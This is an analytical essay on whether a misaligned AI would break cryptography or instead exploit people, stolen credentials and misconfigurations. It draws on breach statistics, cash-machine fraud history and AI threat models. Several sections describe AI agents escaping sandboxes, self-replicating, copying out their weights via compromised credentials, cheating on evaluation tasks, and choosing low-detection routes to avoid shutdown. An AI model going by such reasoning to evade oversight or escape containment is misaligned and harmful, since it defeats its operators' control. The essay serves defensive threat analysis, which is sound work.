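# Would a misaligned AI need to break cryptography, or only exploit people and misconfigurations?

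## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Organisations protect their computer systems with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves identity, and also with passwords, access rules, software updates, and employees who decide whom to let in. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals, or uses methods, that its operators did not intend and would not accept. Suppose such a system is an agent, a program that carries out tasks by acting on computers by itself, and it tries to reach a file store that nobody gave it access to. It could attack the cryptography, or it could talk an employee into helping, use a password that someone left in a shared folder, or get in through a service that its owner set up carelessly.

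The answer matters for defence because new cryptographic standards don't protect a password stored in a shared folder. Both routes of attack were in the news in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Working from inside OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

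### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually takes several steps. ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' behaviour under fifteen goals, from gathering information beforehand to destroying data at the end. The reader needs only a few for now: getting in, gaining more rights, moving to other machines and carrying out the attack's purpose.

Suppose a freight company has a bookkeeper, an administrator who manages its computers, and a server that holds its payment records. An intruder, human or AI, wants to redirect the company's payments. The intruder phones the bookkeeper, pretends to be from the support desk, and persuades her to read out a login code. This provides a foothold, the initial access that makes further steps possible. Her account opens her own mail and spreadsheets but not the payment server. However, her computer has a maintenance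 program that runs with administrator rights and accepts commands from any user, because someone misconfigured it years ago. The intruder uses it to become an administrator of that one machine. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls this step privilege escalation, and notes that intruders can often enter and explore a network without special rights but need higher ones to achieve their goals.

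The machine also holds a saved password that the administrator reuses on the payment server. The intruder uses it to log in to that server, a step called lateral movement. MITRE observes that an intruder who moves with legitimate credentials may be harder to notice than one who installs remote-access tools. The intruder then edits the payment records, which completes the attack.

Real intrusions don't always follow these stages neatly. An intruder may lose a foothold when someone changes a password, and one who happens to phone the administrator can skip a stage. The stages are still worth separating, because an intruder can get in one way and reach the target another way. Breach reports call the route to the first foothold the initial access vector. Statistics about initial access vectors therefore don't cover the later stages, and cryptography could fail at any of those.

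In the freight company example, the phone call was phishing, which means using a message or voice call to trick someone into giving access or running something harmful. The wrongly ticked box was a misconfiguration, which means the software worked as written but was set to allow more than its owner intended. If the maintenance program had obeyed everyone because of an error in its code, that error would have been a vulnerability, a defect that lets someone do what the software should forbid. Software makers fix most vulnerabilities once they learn of them, and customers who have not installed the fix remain at risk. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the makers do not yet know of, so no fix exists. The saved password was a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer, including access tokens and private keys. MITRE lists further ways in that the example leaves out, including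 tampering with software before it reaches the customer and abusing a trusted outside firm's access.

### What cryptography does

Cryptography keeps data secret when a person opens a banking page, proves identity when they stay logged in to a mail account, and proves that software is genuine when their phone updates itself. *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (Barker, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two components of cryptography, an algorithm and a key. The algorithm is a mathematical function that anyone may look up, and the key is a value that goes into the function. Security should depend on the secrecy of the key and never on the secrecy of the algorithm.

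Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which is useless without the right key. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. This is fast, but both sides must share the key beforehand, which is awkward for a customer and a bank that have never met. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of related keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Public-key algorithms are slow, so systems often combine the two methods. The sender generates a new symmetric key, encrypts that short key with the receiver's public key and sends it. Both sides then use symmetric encryption for everything else.

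All this depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time. Cryptographers express the difficulty as security strength, in bits. A strength of *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> operations. For 128 bits that is roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second about ten trillion years. When a system combines algorithms, the weakest sets the level. In Barker's example, a signature made with a 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used public-key algorithm (112 bits of strength), and a companion function of 128 bits has a strength of 112 bits. These strengths are estimates based on the best known attacks, so a new mathematical idea can lower one even if the systems that depend on it don't change.

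Digital signatures use the key pair in the other direction. The signer's computer computes a short fingerprint of the document, called a hash, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The receiver's computer hashes the document it received and uses the public key to check the result against the signature. If anyone has altered even a single character, the check fails. The receiver still has to know whose public key it is, so a trusted authority signs statements, called certificates, that tie a key to a name.

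A signing key is the secret number that produces digital signatures, so whoever holds it can issue software or tokens that others trust. A phone, for example, installs an update if the maker's signature on it is valid. A token is a piece of data, often signed, that a service sends to a browser or program after login to use in place of the password for the following hours or days. The service treats whoever presents the token as the user.

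A sufficiently large quantum computer would break the public-key algorithms that most of this has relied on. Post-quantum cryptography means newer public-key standards built on mathematics meant to resist such machines. NIST (2024) published the first three finished standards in August 2024, when some experts expected a capable quantum computer within a decade.

### Four ways the protection fails

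Suppose the freight company now encrypts its payment records and configures its server to accept only signed tokens. An intruder can still defeat these protections in four ways.

The intruder may break the algorithm itself, for example by computing the company's private key from its public one or recovering the records from the ciphertext alone. Barker counts an encryption algorithm as broken when someone can find the key, or the plaintext without the key, with an acceptable amount of work. Defeating a cryptographic algorithm by mathematics or computation, without being given the key, is called cryptanalysis. It can rely on computing power alone or on better mathematics. NIST approved the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 and withdrew it in 2005 because computers had become fast enough to make its protection inadequate. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)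 reports a mathematical attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK. A practical break of a widely used algorithm would reach further than the other failures, because it would apply to every system that relied on that algorithm.

A sound algorithm can also be implemented or used badly. The server's code might contain a mistake that makes it accept tokens whose signatures do not match. The company might encrypt each small block of data separately under one key, so that identical blocks look identical once encrypted and reveal patterns in the records. It might derive its key from an easily guessed password. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) collected the known vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs call on for encryption and signatures. Only 27.2% were cryptographic issues, while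 37.2% were memory-safety errors, which are mistakes in handling a computer's memory that can occur in any software. The study counted vulnerabilities, so these percentages do not give the share of break-ins that exploited each type.

In the stolen-key case, the intruder copies the company's signing key from the administrator's laptop and uses it to issue tokens. The server checks each token, correctly finds the signature valid, and gives the intruder access to the records, so neither the algorithm nor the code has failed.

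Finally, the intruder may avoid the protection altogether. People can work only with readable data, so the system must decrypt it somewhere. An intruder logged in as the administrator can read the payment records just as the administrator can, even if the disk is encrypted. Using a stolen password or token also avoids the protection, because the thief presents a genuine credential and doesn't need the keys that protect the data or sign the tokens.

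Only the broken algorithm is cryptanalysis of a sound design. The other three are ways of bypassing cryptography, which means getting past a sound algorithm by exploiting a faulty check, stealing the key or reading data where it is unencrypted. One definition in NIST's glossary also counts the search for errors in an algorithm's implementation as cryptanalysis, which would move part of the second failure into the first. The narrower sense suits the question better because the owner of faulty code can repair it and keep the algorithm, whereas everyone who uses a broken algorithm has to replace it. A company that still relied on DES today would be a borderline case. An intruder would have to do real computation to read its files, but the design stopped being adequate long ago, so the failure is better attributed to bad use.

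### Where the AI starts

An AI outside the target is in the same position as an ordinary criminal. It has no account or machine on the network, so it must first gain a foothold.

An AI in a sandbox starts with more access. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which operators run an agent to contain its actions. The agent can already execute code on its operators' computer, often for hours at a time, and the boundary between it and everything else consists largely of software and settings. The July incident began with agents in this position. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in a separate sandbox.

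In the third position, the AI works inside an organisation and has credentials. A company that employs an agent to write code or answer customers has to let it into the relevant systems, so the agent does not have to break in first. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* entry in ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, notes that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. Under the opposite policy, least privilege, each user, program or agent gets only the access its task requires. NIST's definition of *least privilege* explicitly includes processes that act on a user's behalf. Least privilege is one part of containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system within the access its operators gave it.

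The answer may depend on what access the AI already has. An outsider that has recorded a company's encrypted traffic, but can't reach either end of the connection, can read it only by breaking the encryption. An agent that reconciles the company's payment records already reads them unencrypted as part of its job. For an agent in a sandbox, the answer depends largely on what the sandbox's boundary consists of and whether anything outside accepts the agent's messages.

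### Need, ability and choice

A misaligned AI would *need* to break cryptography only if no other route to its goal would work. This depends on the target as well as the AI, since the AI wouldn't need to break cryptography if a usable password would get it what it wanted. Whether it would *be able to* break cryptography depends on its skill, its computing power and the state of the mathematics. What it would *choose to* do also depends on other things, such as which route is quicker or more likely to go unnoticed, and what habits it has from its training. An AI that could break an algorithm might still choose to deceive an employee instead.

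METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a similar separation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

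A laboratory result in which a model breaks an algorithm is evidence about the model's ability. If an agent got in with a stolen password, we know that it didn't need cryptanalysis against that target on that occasion, but not what it would have done if the password had failed. Need can also change while the AI stays the same. If the freight company deletes the saved password, corrects the maintenance program and trains its bookkeeper to hang up, the remaining routes are harder and may include an attack on the mathematics.

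## The argument that attackers go around cryptography

Security engineers have argued for decades that intruders rarely need to attack the cryptography itself, because they can usually find an easier way in. Their best early evidence came from cash machines.

### What thieves did to cash machines

In 1992 British bank customers went to court over "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine debits that they denied making. Ross Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge and the customers' expert, later recalled in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015) that 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. The banks insisted that their systems could not be at fault. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read the victims' statements and searched the literature, and published his findings in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993).

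Most of the machines relied on DES and on one secret, the PIN key. The bank encrypted a customer's account number under this key and turned part of the result into a four-digit PIN. Anyone with the PIN key could work out the PIN for any account, so the industry focused on keeping PINs and keys secret.

Most cash-machine thieves did not try to get the encryption key. One clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. Two men in Winchester stood in queues, watched customers type their PINs and picked up their discarded receipts. The bank printed full account numbers on receipts, so the men copied the numbers onto blank cards. Another bank's losses rose tenfold after it stopped requiring two employees to jointly control unissued cards and PINs. It said the change would cut costs but took no steps to reduce staff. A large UK bank wrote each customer's encrypted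 PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account. Criminals took fifteen years to notice that a thief could change the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN.

Anderson also listed subtler technical weaknesses, the kind that equipment makers designed their products to prevent. Only two of those had led to losses, and he thought both could just as well count as implementation failures. He concluded that the industry's threat model, its picture of who would attack and how, "was completely wrong". Designers had worried about what could happen instead of what was likely to, and had imagined thieves with the skills of a government signals agency.

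Cryptanalysis wasn't even very expensive. Banks encrypted the traffic between them with DES, and a study at a Canadian bank estimated that finding one of the keys by trying every possibility would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time. With that key and a tap on the line, a gang could have read every PIN the bank sent or received over the network. Anderson judged this well within the means of organised crime, but reported no theft carried out that way.

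Anderson's survey is limited because he worked for one side of a lawsuit and the banks kept no central records of complaints for him to sample. A theft by someone who had secretly found a key would also have looked like any other phantom withdrawal. Anderson warned that the threat could change abruptly. In many countries, organised crime ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose dramatically once it took an interest.

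### Shamir's law and the view from the NSA

In his Turing Award lecture in June 2003, Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, proposed three laws of security. The third was "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." According to *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004), Shamir said he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in by heavy cryptanalysis. He also cited figures showing that state and local investigators in the US met encryption in 16 of about 1,300 wiretap cases in 2002, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence they needed.

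The qualifier "typically" is needed because states have broken cryptography, with serious consequences. Anderson cites the historian David Kahn, who attributes Norway's rapid fall in the Second World War largely to German codebreakers having solved the Royal Navy's codes. But Anderson treats this as one of many cases in which poor handling of codebooks and cipher machines helped the codebreakers.

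More recent evidence comes from Rob Joyce, who headed Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that hacks foreign networks, when he gave the talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016). The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) quotes him as saying that zero-days are "not that common" in state operations, because other ways in are "easier, less risky, and more productive". He named infected email attachments, removable drives and vulnerabilities that the owner had never patched. His teams kept finding administrators' credentials written into scripts. When they returned to a network two years after testing it and reporting its flaws, many of those flaws were still there.

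Joyce was comparing these methods with zero-days, so his talk supports Shamir's law only by analogy. If state hackers seldom need a secret software flaw, they presumably need a secret flaw in the mathematics of encryption even less often. He also had strong reason to keep quiet about any cryptanalysis the NSA could do.

### What AI-safety writers assumed

Writers on AI safety reached a similar view in a different way. People kept telling Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, that an AI would be harmless if it ran on sealed hardware and could only exchange text with its programmers. He replied that an AI much smarter than a human would persuade someone to let it out. In 2002 he tested this in what he called the AI-box experiment. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they typed to each other for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not let the AI out,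 Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first test or $20 in the second.

Both gatekeepers let him out. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* he says he later played three more games, for stakes of up to thousands of dollars, and won the first and lost the other two. He never revealed what he said in any of the games, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games show that a person can sometimes talk another person out of a firm resolution, which is weak evidence about what an AI could do. The rules he wrote down after the second game also excluded the routes that Anderson and Joyce describe. The gatekeeper had to release the AI voluntarily, so the AI would not win by obtaining a badly restricted internet connection or sweet-talking a night janitor with a phone.

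Later threat models put more weight on computing resources than on conversation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's 2024 work on rogue replication, describes AI systems that copy themselves, spread to other computers and adapt to obstacles without human help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists the main abilities an AI would need in such threat models, including METR's. These are acquiring resources, copying itself out, adapting to its new surroundings and perhaps improving itself, and they do not include cryptanalysis.

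*Signals in the Noise* (2026) includes a detailed scenario in which an agent inside an AI company asks for extra computing power in requests that look legitimate. It then uses compromised credentials for a cloud service to copy out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It pays for more computers with rewards for reporting software flaws. An ordinary criminal with a job at the company could do most of this. The scenario is hypothetical, though, and was written on the assumption that these ordinary routes would be enough.

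### Guessing a key

The time needed to guess a modern key explains much of this confidence. At 10<sup>18</sup> guesses a second, a machine would take 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> seconds, or about ten trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) years, to try all 2<sup>128</sup> values of a 128-bit key. On average it would find the key halfway through, so a million such machines working together would still need about five million years.

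The defender can make this search harder by using a longer key. Schneier (2018), in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, points out that each extra bit of key doubles the work of the search but adds less than one percent to the work of encrypting. DES keys are only 56 bits long, and the same machine would try all 2<sup>56</sup> of them in less than a tenth of a second.

Greater intelligence doesn't speed up blind guessing. It helps only if it finds a shortcut, and people often supply one. A thief with a stolen bank card and three tries should guess the PIN once in 3,333 cases. Anderson reports that in 1992 a bank advised its customers to disguise the PIN as a four-letter word in a grid of random letters and keep the grid beside the card. Only about two dozen words would fit in such a grid, so the thief's chance rose to one in eight.

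### Why an AI that can be shut down would prefer quiet routes

The other cost of an attack is the risk of getting caught. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, ends in detection with probability *d*, and otherwise leads to another attempt. Suppose also that success and detection exclude each other, that the probabilities stay the same and that one detection ends the whole campaign. Call the chance of succeeding before detection *S*. The intruder either succeeds at once or, with probability 1 − *p* − *d*, is back where it started:

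*S* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p*/(*p* + *d*).

In a hypothetical example, a noisy route with *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.10 succeeds first with probability 0.33, while a quiet and easy one with *p* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.02 does so with probability 0.94. The gap widens if an intruder has to get through three such stages in a row, because the noisy route then works about 4% of the time and the quiet one about 82%.

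The overall chance of success depends only on the ratio of *p* to *d*, so a patient intruder can succeed with a method that rarely works on any one attempt. With *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.0005, the overall chance is 0.95, although the intruder needs about 95 attempts on average.

The assumption that one detection ends everything fits an AI better than it fits most criminals. A phishing gang that loses an email account can open another. Operators who catch an AI misbehaving can shut it down and cut off its access everywhere at once, so the AI has more to lose from an attempt that is easy to detect. This no longer holds if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that an agent that leaves its original computers and starts replicating has "no single off switch".

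The formula describes what a careful planner would prefer, but an AI may not plan carefully, and today's agents don't always act that cautiously. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely cheated on its hardest tasks, "often in flagrant and elaborate ways".

The formula doesn't favour deceiving people over doing mathematics, either. An intruder who has a copy of some encrypted data can work on it on its own computers, where the target can't see the work. Then *d* is close to zero and *S* is close to 1, however small *p* is. But the formula leaves out time, and brute force fails because it would take trillions of years. If someone found a shortcut that cut the search to a few days, cryptanalysis could be the hardest attack to detect. An AI in a sandbox would have a harder time hiding the work, because it would be running on its operators' computers.

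### What if mathematics becomes cheap?

Shamir's law depends on the scarcity of good cryptanalysts. Employees who click on links are easier to find, so human attackers go after them instead. Anderson tells of two defendants who tried to get a university student to help them break a bank's home-made algorithm, but the student went to the police. An AI that can do the mathematics itself doesn't have to recruit anyone, and models at Anthropic and OpenAI have already found weaknesses in cryptography that people use.

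The same AI may also write better phishing messages and find misconfigurations faster. If every route gets easier, attackers might still prefer the same ones. But secretly breaking the cryptography would have several advantages the other routes lack, and an intruder might put in extra effort to get them.

A cryptographic break could leave almost no trace. A server that accepts a forged signature records a normal login, whereas an employee who was tricked over the phone may remember the call. An intruder could also reuse the break on one target after another, while a stolen password opens one person's accounts until somebody changes it. If the break were in encryption, the intruder could also read traffic it had recorded years earlier.

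Finally, a broken algorithm is slow to replace. A company can change a password in a minute and install a software fix in days, but replacing an algorithm means changing every program and device that uses it. Schneier called the move to new standards "necessarily slow" and thought in 2018 that there was enough time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems. They know what the new weaknesses are and have strong reason to hurry, and they now expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

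Secrecy about successful breaks also weakens some of the evidence for Shamir's law. Shamir knew of no major break-in by heavy cryptanalysis, but an intelligence agency that had managed one would have tried to hide it. Still, using a secret break risks exposing it. If money keeps disappearing through transactions with valid signatures, investigators will eventually suspect the signature scheme.

### How far could cryptography fail?

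Breaking one algorithm would not end cryptography. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds that differ in which mathematical problems are hard. Understanding them requires two concepts. NP is the class of problems whose answers are quick to check, as when someone tries a key to see whether it decrypts a message. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

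| World | What is hard | What cryptography could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No NP problem is hard (P = NP, or something close to it) | Almost nothing. People would have to prove identity by physical measurements |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems, but the hard cases are themselves hard to find | Hardly more than in Algorithmica |
| Pessiland | Typical NP problems, but nobody can create a hard problem together with its answer | Almost nothing, because there are no one-way functions |
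| Minicrypt | Reversing one-way functions | Digital signatures, and encryption between people who already share a secret |
| Cryptomania | Breaking public-key cryptography as well | Nearly everything, including secrets agreed between strangers over a public line |

Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". All the secure public-key systems known in 1995 were variants of three designs, and people trusted them because twenty years of research had produced no good attack. NIST's post-quantum standards now rest on different mathematics, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported don't affect them, so losing RSA would not put us in Minicrypt.

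Impagliazzo assumed that if a fast algorithm exists, everyone in that world knows it. A misaligned AI might be the only one to know it, and could then read messages that everyone else still believed to be safe. He also ignored the difference between fast in theory and fast in practice. Because of that difference, a proof that P = NP might be no use to an intruder. Complexity theorists count a method as efficient if its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, even if that power is *n*<sup>100</sup>. For a 128-bit key, that is 2<sup>700</sup> steps, far more than the 2<sup>128</sup> needed to try every key.

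Schneier imagined aliens whose superior mathematics could break our cryptography, and asked what people would do. He thought losing all public-key cryptography would be a huge blow, but society could adapt. Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, and the GSM mobile phone standard both used only symmetric encryption. People might collect a key in person when they bought a phone, or piece one together from five separate servers so that they didn't have to trust any single server completely. He was much less worried about symmetric encryption and found it unimaginable that all of it would fall. It depends less on elegant number theory, and designers can easily make it longer and more complicated.

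If other ciphers were broken, we would still have the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that the two sides use once and throw away. No amount of mathematics or computing power can break it, but somebody has to produce, deliver and guard enormous quantities of key. Schneier calls these problems "much, much harder" than designing algorithms. An intruder would go after the couriers and the storerooms, so people would again be the weak point.

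### A break still needs a place to use it

The main reply to the worry about mathematics becoming easy is that breaking an algorithm doesn't by itself give an intruder access. To decrypt messages, the intruder has to get hold of them, which is why Anderson's £30,000 key was useful only with a tap on the line. To use a forged token, the intruder has to reach a server that accepts it. If an agent in a sandbox with no outside connection works out the freight company's private signing key, it can't use the key until it gets out, and to get out it will probably need a vulnerability, a misconfiguration or a helpful person.

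This reply is strong for an agent in a sealed sandbox but much weaker elsewhere. Many companies give their agents internet access because the work requires it, many servers accept connections from anywhere, and public keys are public by design. If an agent is already online, a forged signature could provide the foothold. Breaking the signature scheme could even let the agent out of a sandbox if the only barrier is a program that obeys any correctly signed command.

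But an attacker in a position to use a break in encryption often doesn't need one. An intruder on the freight company's network might record encrypted traffic between the administrator's laptop and the payment server and try to break the encryption. If it can get into the laptop, it can copy the saved password instead.

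## What breach statistics say about how intruders get in

Anderson had to piece together his account of cash-machine thefts case by case, but companies that investigate break-ins now publish annual figures. Three large datasets published in 2026 cover break-ins by people, mostly in 2025. In all three, vulnerabilities, deception and stolen credentials account for most of the break-ins that the publishers classify by method of entry. The datasets differ on whether more intruders get in through software or through people.

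### Three datasets from 2026

The largest is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and contains more than 22,000 breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party.

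Intruders began 31% of the breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. They began 16% with phishing, 13% with credential abuse (logging in with someone else's credentials), and 6% with pretexting, in which the intruder uses an invented story to persuade the victim in a live conversation. Verizon doesn't break down the remaining third. These percentages exclude breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing access they already had. An AI agent that abused its own permissions would be like the employees who misused their access, so the percentages are relevant only to an AI that has to break in.

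Part of the rise in exploited vulnerabilities may come from how Verizon collects its cases. This year it gathered many more of them in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A gang can use one vulnerability against many victims, and each victim counts as a separate breach.

*M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, the Google business that organisations call in after a break-in. Among the cases where Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in, 32% began with an exploited vulnerability, 11% with voice phishing and 9% with stolen credentials. In 10%, the intruder took over access that another intruder had already gained. Malicious or infected websites accounted for 8%, insiders for 6%, compromised outside firms for 5%, and email phishing for 6%, down from 22% in 2022.

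Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the company's Unit 42 team handled in 2025, at large organisations in over 50 countries. It attributes 65% of initial access to "identity-based techniques". These include social engineering (deceiving people) and the misuse of credentials, according to the company's press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), which attributes 22% of initial access to vulnerabilities.

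| How the intruder got in | Verizon | Mandiant | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 22% |
| Phishing by email or other message | 16% | 6% (email only) | not separate |
| Phone call or other live conversation | 6% | 11% (voice phishing) | not separate |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% | not separate |
| Deception and credentials together | 35% | 26% | 65% |

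### Why the reports disagree

The companies classify the same event differently. Verizon would have called the intruder's phone call to get a login code from the freight company's bookkeeper pretexting, Mandiant would have called it voice phishing, and Palo Alto Networks would have called it an identity-based technique. The last row of the table combines the narrower categories so that the companies' figures are roughly comparable. Verizon's combined figure for deception and credentials is slightly higher than its figure for vulnerabilities, although its headline finding is that vulnerabilities are now the most common way in.

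Adding up the categories still leaves a large gap between 65% and the other two totals. Differences between the firms' clients probably explain some of it. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 42% of breaches in retail to exploited vulnerabilities but only 20% in healthcare, so a firm that investigates mostly hospitals would publish very different figures from one that investigates shops. About a third of the breaches in Verizon's data happened at small and medium-sized businesses, while Palo Alto Networks worked with large organisations. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, and a broad category can make a problem look bigger.

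The cases also differ. Verizon's percentages cover confirmed data disclosures. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its investigations, so many of the others might not count as breaches under Verizon's definition.

Verizon also changed its categories this year, listing pretexting as a way in for the first time. Previously, if a caller persuaded a help desk to reset a password and then logged in with it, the case could count as credential abuse. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but it would have been 16% under the old categories, so about three points of the nine-point fall come from the relabeling.

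Mandiant calculates its percentages only from intrusions whose entry route is known, and Verizon likewise leaves unknown values out of its sample sizes. If investigators find the route in 60 out of 100 cases, and 20 of those began with a vulnerability, then vulnerabilities account for 33% of the traced cases but 20% of all cases.

Untraced cases matter because they probably differ from the rest. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the Mandiant findings by the company's head of consulting (Kutscher, 2026), describes spies who install hidden software on network equipment and stay for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time they notice such an intruder, the record of how it got in is gone. The most patient and skilled attackers are therefore the most likely to be missing from the percentages.

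The disagreement leaves it very uncertain how often intruders exploit software compared with people. Vulnerabilities are about a third as common as deception and credentials in Palo Alto Networks' cases, and somewhat more common in Mandiant's. But even by the lowest figure, human intruders use vulnerabilities in 22% of cases, and an AI that could exploit only people and misconfigurations would lack that route.

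### What intruders do after they get in

Misconfigurations hardly appear in the table because they often matter after the intruder has got in. The freight company's intruder got in by phone and only then used the badly configured maintenance program. Palo Alto Networks judges that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the intruder in more than 90% of its cases. That figure depends on hindsight, since an investigator who knows how a break-in happened can nearly always name something that would have stopped it. Palo Alto Networks also examined more than 680,000 cloud identities (the users, roles and programs that can act in a cloud account) and found that 99% had more permissions than they needed, including some that had gone unused for 60 days or more.

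Credentials also matter more once the intruder is inside. Only 13% of the breaches Verizon studied began with credential abuse, but 39% involved it at some point. Mandiant's investigators, who classify what they see using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of techniques, saw intruders copy credentials out of a computer's operating system in 13.6% of cases and find them unprotected, for example in files or settings, in 10.4%. Intruders connected to other machines through Windows' remote desktop, an ordinary administrator's tool, in 22.1% of cases. They exploited a vulnerability to gain higher rights in only 1.0%.

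That last figure fits Shamir and Joyce's view. Most of these intruders could have looked for a vulnerability that gave them administrator access, but finding an administrator's password was easier. The counts are lower limits because investigators can record only what left traces, and copying a password from a file may leave fewer traces than running an exploit.

### How long weaknesses stay open

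An intruder who finds no way in today may find one later, because organisations are often slow to fix vulnerabilities. CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists those that attackers have already used, had 1,526 entries in February 2026. Verizon combined scans from more than 13,000 organisations and found that in 2025 they fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities on every affected machine, down from 38% the year before. They fixed 58% on some machines and 16% on none. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

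A separate analysis of more than a billion scan records counts each occurrence of a vulnerability. After 28 days, 35% were still open, and about 9% looked unlikely to close any time soon. These figures look better than the median of 43 days because that median measures complete fixes, which a single neglected machine can delay. Organisations closed only 30% to 40% of occurrences in the first week, a share that barely changed over four years. Verizon suggests this pace may be close to the fastest organisations can manage.

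The main reason seems to be the amount of work. The median organisation had 16 listed vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. If each stays open for 43 days, the average number open on any given day is

16 × 43 / 365 ≈ 1.9.

At any moment, a typical organisation seems to have about two unrepaired vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. This is a rough estimate, because it treats medians as averages. The true average is probably higher, since a few vulnerabilities stay open for a very long time. Some of the unrepaired vulnerabilities will be on machines that an intruder can't reach.

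Attackers are much faster. Palo Alto Networks found that they start scanning for a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its announcement, and many attack before then. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before the fix came out. The three vulnerabilities Mandiant saw exploited most often were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Joyce's 2016 remark that zero-days were "not that common" may no longer hold for serious break-ins.

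Attackers still try to exploit old vulnerabilities, presumably because the attempts sometimes work. Over twelve months, sensors detected attempts to exploit 991 of the catalogue's entries. Nearly half of those were attacked almost continuously, on 96% of days on average. Four fifths of this last group had been public since before 2024.

Passwords and permissions can take longer to fix than software. Verizon obtained a small dataset from inside the cloud accounts of firms that other organisations rely on. Resolving half of the findings about weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, took about a month to fix. A software fix comes ready-made, but someone has to decide which permissions an employee or program can do without, which Verizon calls almost impossible under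 normal time pressure.

Delays like these suit an AI that can wait. An agent inside a company could check the same servers every day for months, and it would have several weeks to exploit any new vulnerability. It would not need to find the vulnerability itself, since the catalogue is public.

### Looking for cryptanalysis in the data

Verizon's contributors describe their cases in a common vocabulary called VERIS, which would let them record an intruder breaking cryptography. *Threat Actions*, the part of the VERIS documentation that covers attackers' methods, lists cryptanalysis as an example of hacking, alongside brute force and other attacks.

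Ransomware is the most common action on Verizon's list, appearing in 48% of breaches. Stolen credentials appear in 36% and exploited vulnerabilities in 32%. A large group called "Other" ranks between ransomware and stolen credentials. It covers hacking and malicious software that contributors knew about but couldn't classify, and it could include a few unrecognised cryptanalytic attacks.

Even an exact count of cryptanalysis would include attacks that did not break the algorithm itself. MITRE's *CAPEC-97*, the entry for cryptanalysis in a catalogue of attack patterns, notes that the weakness is sometimes in how people applied the algorithm. This report treats those cases as bypasses.

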